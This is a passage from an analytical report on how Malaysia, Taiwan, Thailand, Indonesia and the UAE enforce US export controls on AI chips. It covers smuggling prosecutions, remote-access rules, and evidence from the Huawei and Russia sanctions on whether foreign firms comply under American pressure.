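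The ministry also plans to collect information about customers, which it does not yet have. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. Some don't know who the final users are. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own servers. Speedmatrix is one such tenant, so a disclosure rule that applied only to the building's owner could miss Speedmatrix's customers.

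People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that may be ordinary cloud computing. But if a quarter of the Chinese half, or 175 megawatts, ran H100 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, that would be 17,500 servers, or 140,000 chips, before allowing for the power used by cooling. The export permit would not affect any of them, because rented chips stay in Malaysia.

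### A trade agreement that never took effect

The ministry officially holds that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States suggests the opposite. Its preamble, as published by The American Presidency Project, refers to "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". Hector (2025), a critic of the agreement, says Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to align with all unilateral American export controls in force and to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List.

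The Malaysian government expected objections to Article 5.2 of its trade agreement with the United States. The trade ministry (MITI)'s *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) includes a question on whether the article could undermine the country's sovereignty.

The agreement then stalled. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that had given Malaysia its reason to sign. Johari called the deal "null and void" the next month, in Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). By July he was describing it as undecided and promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Article 5.2 therefore cannot explain what Malaysia has done. The export permit also predates the agreement by three months.

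Malaysia has nevertheless started to do some of what the clause describes. After BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, the Malaysian government said it would instruct data-centre operators to refuse the listed companies hosting, floor space and other services. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also quotes the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying "We will comply." An instruction to stop leasing space is in one way broader than the Entity List, which mainly restricts supplies. So far Malaysia has only promised to give the instruction, and it is unclear what would happen to an operator that ignored it.

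### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, the new American restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

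For an economy growing at about 5% a year, a loss of 0.19 points is about 4% of a year's growth. That is modest for the country but serious for some companies. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week the Megaspeed scandal broke.

CIMB's figure is an estimate of what American restrictions could cost, and so a rough measure of Washington's leverage. Strict Malaysian enforcement could cause losses lasting far longer than six months if operators had to give up most of their Chinese customers for good and others did not take the space. A government comparing these losses would probably enforce just enough to keep receiving chips. It would stop re-exports, which bring Malaysia little, sooner than rentals, which fill its data centres.

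Washington has leverage over Malaysia through trade as well as chips. Malaysia exported about 233 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2025, and Johari has warned that an American trade investigation could still lead to higher tariffs.

### Taiwan's prosecutions

Taiwan has stronger reasons of its own to keep advanced technology from China, which claims the island. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted companies, according to Clubic's *Nvidia GPU : Taïwan lance sa première grande offensive contre la contrebande IA*. The *Taipei Times* calls the resulting export restrictions unprecedented. But Taiwan did not restrict AI servers in the same way, and for years it stayed out of the argument over American chip controls.

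Taiwan's first criminal case over AI servers began on 20 May 2026, when prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had 12 locations searched. They then asked a court to detain three people suspected of forging export documents, as Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports. The prosecutors said they had opened the case without first coordinating with American authorities.

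On 24 August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager in Taiwan and two employees of Super Micro's Taiwanese operation. They allege that the group obtained 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips by pretending the servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four reached mainland China, and customs stopped the other 56. The fullest account is *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

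| Deliveries | Servers | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| First two batches | 66 | 16 went straight from Taiwan to mainland China, and 50 went through Indonesia |
| Third batch | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong, and customs stopped 56 declared for Japan |

On paper, the companies' own checks were strict. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's approved list and declare the end user, and they could not resell the servers. Anyone buying eight or more at once also had to accept an inspection. According to prosecutors, a Super Micro employee told the buyers in advance what reviewers would ask, and others made it look as if the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre. The Nvidia manager allegedly hid the fact that the money came from mainland companies. The case gives reason to doubt that seller checks can replace local police, because the people accused of defeating the checks include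 the sellers' own employees.

Taiwan has not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing, and Super Micro says it is cooperating and is not a target, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Eight defendants face charges of forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth faces charges over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor (Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). Prosecutors want sentences of 18 months to five years, but the charges remain unproven.

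Prosecutors had to charge forgery and breach of trust because sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan. The economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 12 October that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make such shipments a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no date for the change. The Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* puts the maximum penalty at five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500.

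The fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. Prosecutors say two of the organisers made $21.2 million from the 74 servers after paying for them, or about $287,000 per server. The maximum fine is less than a third of the profit on one server. Prison and confiscation of the proceeds would be stronger deterrents.

Kung explained the planned controls by pointing to Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States, in which "we have made quite some commitments", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The deal, signed early in 2026, cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) says the deal's provisions on economic security cooperation go further than Taiwan's existing export controls and investment screening.

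### Thailand and Indonesia

The largest American smuggling case, the Super Micro-related indictment, involves a Southeast Asian buyer. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Super Micro, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not reach OBON for comment.

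If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Thai government would have to investigate a company involved in its own AI plans, with weaker legal tools than its neighbours have. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre, says that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework. Indonesia has no dedicated framework and relies on scattered customs and trade laws. That may be why 50 of the servers in the Taiwanese case allegedly travelled through Indonesia.

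Both countries have a lot to lose from a cut in chip supplies. Thailand attracted $9 billion of data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025, more than twice as much as Malaysia, according to United Nations figures that CNA cites. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 Nvidia told server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately while it adapted to the new American rules.

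### The United Arab Emirates: access in return for undertakings

The United Arab Emirates secured access to chips by letting Americans see how it uses them. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a voluntary system to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The two governments also have an assurance agreement. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, says in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that the resulting safeguards cover physical diversion of chips and remote access to them.

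This system covers remote users, unlike Malaysia's export permit. But it depends on promises by one company that wants more chips, and nobody outside the two governments can easily tell how well it works.

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a more trusted group of countries. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and Core42, no longer need licences for advanced chips. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that G42's licence-free access lasts at least nine months.

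The department's notice cited Emirati help in the war against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Chip security was not the main reason Washington gave. Democrats have called an Emirati investment in a company owned by the Trump family a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The Emirates may well have good safeguards, but its new status is not evidence that a country can obtain such a status through good safeguards alone.

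### American inspections abroad

Because end-use checks depend on consent, a host government can refuse one, though a refusal could count against it when BIS decides on licences.

BIS is also short of staff, and Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. A team inspecting one a week would need more than two years to visit them all, and a dishonest tenant could move its servers the day after an inspection.

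Even repeated inspections may not settle whether a company has broken export controls. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out on-site checks over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal activity. The Malaysian ministry later said that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. BIS put the company on the Entity List 11 months after Megaspeed's statement. Inspectors can count the servers in a room, but they need purchase records to know how many should be there, and Malaysia says it does not have those records.

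### Why governments enforce

The table compares what each government can do under its own law, with Singapore included for reference.

| Place | Local legal basis | What it covers | Known cases | Penalties | American leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act permit since July 2025; customs law | US AI chips leaving the country, but not imports or rentals | Police inquiry since April 2025; no charges announced | Criminal | Chip licences, tariffs |
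| Taiwan | Forgery and breach of trust; export controls planned | False paperwork now, unauthorised server exports later | Nine people charged in August 2026 | Up to five years in prison | Trade agreement, security support |
| Singapore | Fraud and money-laundering law | Lies to suppliers and dealing in the proceeds | Five people and six companies charged | Up to 20 years in prison for fraud | Chip licences |
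| Thailand | Export control framework, not fully implemented | Little in practice | No Thai charges known | Unclear | Chip licences |
| Indonesia | Scattered customs and trade laws | No dedicated chip control | None known | Depends on the law used | Chip licences |
| UAE | Agreement with Washington and company undertakings | Location and use of G42's chips | None known | Loss of licence-free access | Approved status |

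Taiwan comes closest to enforcing the controls because it believes in them. It restricted Huawei and SMIC before it had a trade agreement to honour, and its prosecutors say they did not wait for an American request. Yet Taiwan left chip smuggling itself legal for more than three years after the American controls began, and its own minister presents the planned change in the law as part of a trade deal.

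Host governments show concern for their reputations. The Keelung prosecutors accused the defendants of severely damaging Taiwan's international image. Malaysia made its police inquiry public only after the Megaspeed scandal put the country in the news. But concern for reputation is hard to separate from concern for access to chips, because Washington's opinion matters most.

The timing and scope of Malaysia's measures suggest that the main motive was access to American chips. In July 2025, the month Malaysia introduced its permit, the US was preparing licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. The planned disclosure duties apply only to chips that the US controls. Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, describe Malaysia as a country that both the US and China court. It signed cooperation agreements with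 China in April 2025, then distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei's AI chips in May, after new American guidance.

Fulcrum argues that many governments in the region are limited by institutional capacity rather than political will, since regulators often lack the skills to trace a buyer's owners through several holding companies. That is probably true of ownership, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Malaysia doesn't know who imports its chips. The government could have found out by requiring a simple import permit, and it chose not to.

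A government that enforces in order to keep its access to chips will respond to what Washington rewards, and those rewards have so far been confusing. Singapore had brought criminal charges and Malaysia had its permit system, but in November 2026 BIS put both under the same licence requirement as Thailand and Indonesia, which had done less. The Emirates had received licence-free chips four months earlier, largely for reasons unrelated to smuggling. BIS could correct this through its licence decisions. If Malaysian companies get chips no faster than Indonesian ones, Malaysia's government will have little reason to bring a case that frightens investors.

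## Disputed question: do foreign firms change their conduct under American threats?

In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC gave up its second-largest customer, Huawei, because of an American rule that American police could not have enforced in Taiwan. Small trading companies have allegedly kept sending Nvidia servers to China despite equally strict rules. The most likely explanation is that TSMC had far more to lose.

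### Two firms and one rule

For a company that cares only about money, diversion pays if:

gain from diversion > chance of detection × loss if detected

The table applies this to two invented firms, each of which could make $5 million by sending a batch of servers to China. The manufacturer needs American tools, earns dollars and has factories it cannot move. The trading company is six months old, rents its office and owns nothing in the United States.

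| | Manufacturer | Trading company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from diversion | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of detection | 1% | 50% |
| Loss if detected | $10 billion | $200,000 |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Does diversion pay? | No | Yes |

A chance of detection above 0.05% is enough to deter the manufacturer, but even certain detection would not deter the trading company, because it would cost the company only $200,000. A larger fine would make no difference, since the company cannot pay more than it has. If BIS puts it on the Entity List, its owners can register another company and carry on.

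Threatening the owner personally with prison could work better. Suppose the owner would give up $20 million to stay out of prison. Any chance of prison above 25% would then outweigh the $5 million gain. But American officials can't arrest someone in Johor, so that chance depends mainly on the local police.

Washington can also threaten the companies the trader relies on, such as its bank. If the bank earns $100,000 for handling the payment and values its access to dollars at $10 billion, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing that access cancels out the fee. The bank has good reason to refuse the payment even if the trader is willing to take the risk.

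Data-centre operators are somewhere between the two invented firms. They have buildings and debts and need next year's chips, but many are young companies, and some rent their buildings.

### Huawei's suppliers

TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in May 2020, and it stopped shipments in mid-September, when the rule's grace period ended. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, or roughly $5 billion. TSMC used American equipment to make all its advanced chips, so defying the rule would have put most of its business at risk.

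Obeying cost TSMC little because other customers wanted the factory capacity that Huawei left behind. TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in 2021, its first full year without Huawei. The case is strong evidence that a large foreign manufacturer will obey when it depends on American tools and can replace the lost customer. It is weaker evidence about a data centre in Johor that may have no other customers to rent its chips to. If the allegations about Sophgo are true, Huawei also later obtained chips made by TSMC despite the company's obedience.

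Hard drive makers faced the same rule. The Japanese company Toshiba and the American company Western Digital stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Seagate continued for about a year and became Huawei's only source of new hard drives. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed on its own. BIS said this was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales.

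A fine of that size deters less than it seems to. If the profit was $140 million, the chance of detection had to be above 47% for the fine alone to outweigh it. Detection was very likely here, because only three companies make hard drives and two had publicly dropped the customer. It is much less likely when one of several hundred resellers sells a few servers. BIS also suspended a more serious punishment, a five-year ban on receiving American exports, which would take effect if Seagate broke the settlement terms.

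Seagate said it had believed its sales were legal. It is also an imperfect example of a foreign firm, because it is registered in Ireland but has its main offices in California. Toshiba, the better example, obeyed without being fined.

Other large companies have broken the rules partly by misreading them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, moved some assembly to South Korea after BIS listed one of its customers. Its compliance staff wrongly applied a test from import law and concluded that the machines counted as foreign-made. The company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. In the Bosch case, BIS blamed a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to apply the new product rule. A bigger penalty would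 not have helped either team understand the rules, but it might have led their employers to hire more lawyers.

### How suppliers respond to a listing

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies American companies with Chinese customers that BIS put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It uses a database of business relationships drawn from company filings, press releases and news reports. It follows each affected supplier from three years before the listing to three years after, and compares it with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

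The affected suppliers went further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. The paper also reports that they started 60% to 68% fewer new ones, but the coefficients in its table imply a drop of only about 38% to 41%. The suppliers may have feared that these customers would resell goods to a listed company, or that BIS would list them next.

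Investors expected the retreat to be expensive. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than overall market movements would explain in the 20 trading days after a listing, an average loss of $857 million per company. Their revenue later fell by over 8% compared with similar firms, and their workforce by nearly 7%.

Companies in allied countries (the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada) that sold to the listed Chinese firms gained 14% to 17% in revenue compared with similar companies. Across all suppliers outside the United States, the increase was under 5% and barely distinguishable from zero.

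Most of these sales were probably legal, because many foreign-made goods fall outside the American rules. The figures therefore do not show that allied companies defied Washington, and harsher penalties would not prevent sales that are already legal. The figures also cover total revenue, so the extra money may have come from other customers. But they do support the concern in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the paper. The reply argues that the main danger is foreign competitors undercutting the controls, rather than American companies losing a sale to Huawei.

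The study is only a rough guide to how foreign firms respond to AI chip controls. Its data end in 2022 or 2023, so most of the listings came before the chip controls. It also covers sanctions on named buyers, many of whom could switch to a European or Japanese supplier, whereas buyers of leading AI chips have few alternatives to Nvidia. The study would also miss shell companies that buy servers for hidden customers, because they don't announce those relationships in press releases.

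### Do buyers avoid American parts?

Company executives often predict that foreign customers will drop American technology because they fear the next rule. Measured evidence of this is much scarcer, and most of it concerns Chinese companies that had no choice.

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms started about 50% to 60% more relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did. The American share of the listed firms' suppliers fell by about a quarter, while their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

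The new suppliers do not seem to have fully replaced the old ones. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared the accounts of listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that a listing cut a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical listed firm survived.

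That estimate may overstate the damage, because the data do not show whether listed firms moved business into new companies. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, and Honor could then buy American chips again. The sale reduced Huawei's revenue, but Honor phones stayed on the market. The same problem affects any estimate of how much a listing hurts a reseller that can move its customers to another company.

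Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed companies spent more on research or filed more patents. One study found that Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American rule raised their research spending by roughly 50%. These figures measure effort rather than products that can replace American ones. Chinese toolmakers' growing share of their home market is better evidence that substitutes are gaining. But both American restrictions and Beijing's industrial policy pushed buyers towards these toolmakers, and the trend does not show how much each contributed.

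The buyers who matter most to the lost-markets argument are those outside China who could still choose American products. The study by Crosignani and colleagues hints that some of them left. Affected American suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13% compared with similar firms. Chinese companies made up only about 9% of their customers on average, so even losing all of them would not explain the whole decline. The shares of customers from the European Union and from friendly Asian countries did not change significantly, which suggests that the numbers there fell roughly in line with the total.

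This is far from proof of avoidance. Given the margin of error, the 13% figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%, and the loss of some Chinese customers could explain a fall near the bottom of that range. The data also don't show why companies ended relationships. A European company, for example, may have left because its supplier was cutting staff. Nobody seems to have measured whether data centres in Asia or the Gulf are choosing other chips over Nvidia's because of American rules.

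### Trade with Russia before the threat to banks

Many countries did not join the export controls that the United States and its partners imposed on Russia in 2022. Russia could still buy restricted goods through those countries, much as Chinese users allegedly get AI chips through Southeast Asia. In December 2023 Washington threatened foreign banks that handled payments for some of these goods. Comparing trade before and after that date therefore gives some idea of what a threat can do.

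Large quantities of restricted goods still reached Russia under the earlier controls. According to KSE (2024), a research institute in Kyiv, Russia imported $8.77 billion of "priority battlefield goods", which include microelectronics, in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Hilgenstock (2025), in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, estimates that Chinese producers supplied about 60% of these goods in 2023. Companies based in the countries that had imposed the controls made most of the rest, often in factories elsewhere.

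Controls can reduce trade even when some goods still get through. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues found from Russian customs records that Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%, and that rerouting through third countries replaced only part of the loss. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) found that direct European exports fell similarly sharply, while China, India and Turkey sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods.

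*To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which companies obeyed the sanctions. It compares individual shipments of restricted and unrestricted products, before and after the invasion, from India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico, none of which had joined the sanctions.

| Type of exporter in the four countries | Change in exports of restricted products to Russia, relative to other products |
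|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of companies from sanctioning countries | Down 34% |
| Subsidiaries of companies from other countries | Up 6% |
| Local companies | Up 36% |

The subsidiaries had parent companies that Western governments could punish. Among local companies, those that sold more of their goods to sanctioning countries were more likely to cut their restricted exports to Russia, since they risked losing those markets. Local companies that mainly bought from sanctioning countries increased their restricted exports. They risked losing Western supplies, but they could reduce that risk by buying through another company, and few such intermediaries had faced penalties.

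This is a bad sign for controls on chip resellers, which typically buy American products and sell them in Asia, because the threat to cut off supplies worked poorly in the Russian trade. The threat should work better on a data-centre operator that needs thousands of Nvidia's newest chips every year, because another company buying on its behalf would struggle to place such a large order unnoticed.

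### After the threat to banks

The December 2023 order threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they helped Russia buy certain goods for its war industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia then delayed or refused payments connected with Russia. CEPA's *The Slow Strangulation of Russia Sanctions* reports that several Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russia in March 2024, and more followed over the summer. Chinese suppliers also began asking for export declarations when a buyer paid from Kyrgyzstan, a common route for goods bound for Russia.

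Turkey's exports to Russia also fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Its exports of goods with military uses to Russia and neighbouring countries fell by 40%, to $93 million. The second figure includes neighbours such as Kazakhstan, so traders had not simply rerouted the goods through them.

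These comparisons are only over time, with no control group of unaffected banks or countries. Total Turkish exports to Russia fell almost as much as exports of the sensitive goods, so either the banks avoided Russian business in general or something else was also reducing trade. The 40% fall to $93 million was also small, at about $62 million in a quarter. Russia had been importing about $2.6 billion of priority goods per quarter in 2023, though the two categories may not match exactly.

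Hilgenstock considers the order one of the most effective measures against Russia, but thinks it raised prices rather than stopping the trade. He adds that in almost two years Washington did not have to punish a bank. This is slightly overstated, because the US Treasury sanctioned a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, in January 2025, but by then other banks had been refusing payments for about a year.

By late October 2025 the European Union had sanctioned 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the United States 215. Hilgenstock reports that the American sanctions had the greatest effect, and attributes this to the implied threat against anyone who deals with a listed ship, which European sanctions lacked. This comparison is better evidence than a single before-and-after figure, though American officials may also have picked ships that were easier to stop.

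A threat can stop one company without stopping the project it works on. In December 2019, Congress approved sanctions on ships laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Allseas, a Swiss-based company with customers around the world, stopped work almost immediately. Russian ships, whose owners had less to lose, finished the pipeline in 2021.

A similar threat to banks over AI chips could raise smugglers' costs. But a bank in Singapore can give up its Russian customers much more easily than its Chinese ones. It would also have to pick out suspicious payments for servers from an enormous lawful trade, and those payments might look like ordinary transfers between two local companies. Chinese banks that obeyed could face penalties under Beijing's new laws against complying with foreign sanctions.

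### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

Shares in the Malaysian company YTL Power fell by nearly 10% on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, according to Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. Alibaba fell by 5% and Tencent by 3%, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by 7%. Investors apparently expected Chinese companies to lose some rented computing power and buy more chips at home. The expected shift has not yet appeared in sales.

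Singapore's companies were less affected. The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule* reports that Keppel DC REIT, a large data-centre property fund, fell by nearly 1%, while Singtel rose by 2.5%. Singtel's AI cloud mainly serves public bodies and researchers in Singapore. The contrast suggests investors were considering each company's customers, though the Megaspeed scandal, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and a wider fall in AI shares happened in the same month.

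YTL Power's shares fell another 10.4% on 26 November, while the main Malaysian share index rose over 1.2%. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) attributes the fall to news that Nvidia had told Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. Regional cloud executives complained that American officials had set a deadline for licences without explaining how to apply. The halt is evidence that an American supplier obeyed the rule, and Malaysian operators had no say in it.

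Lenders' decisions are better evidence of whether foreign companies respond to the threat. The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* reports that several bankers reviewing deals that depended on Chinese customers had declined or paused them. Asia-Pacific data-centre companies have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often using customer contracts or the chips themselves as security. Only some of those contracts are with Chinese companies, so the $49 billion does not measure the loans at risk.

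In the months before the rule appeared, some lenders had become cautious and asked for higher upfront payments and large termination fees on loans for chips that Chinese customers would use. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, was seeking to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand to serve Tencent. One proposed condition would have required it to repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a list of restricted companies. CNA also quotes an adviser to AI companies who said that some Malaysian data-centre deals were on hold before the rule.

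Loan conditions like these can give a young operator something to lose. If a lender could also demand repayment when a borrower broke American export rules, an operator with $300 million of debt would be much more like the manufacturer than the trading company, but a smuggler who pays in cash would be unaffected.

Uncertainty about the rule may also stop some lawful business. One lender to PaleBlueDot AI, an American company with chips in Japan for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, was taking legal advice. It had reason to do so, because the limit on computing power for Chinese companies applies in Japan, even though The Business Times describes the country as outside the new rule.

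A property consultant in Johor says in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that investors have become more selective but have not left the region. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American cloud companies, which would protect many Malaysian builders. One of them expects chip orders for projects already under way to stay largely intact for the next six to twelve months.

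These events all happened within three weeks and mainly show what investors and lenders expect. Operators with large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so many have not yet had to choose between those customers and future chip supplies. Even if the biggest operators then report less Chinese business, their customers may have moved to several smaller data centres that are each below the limit.
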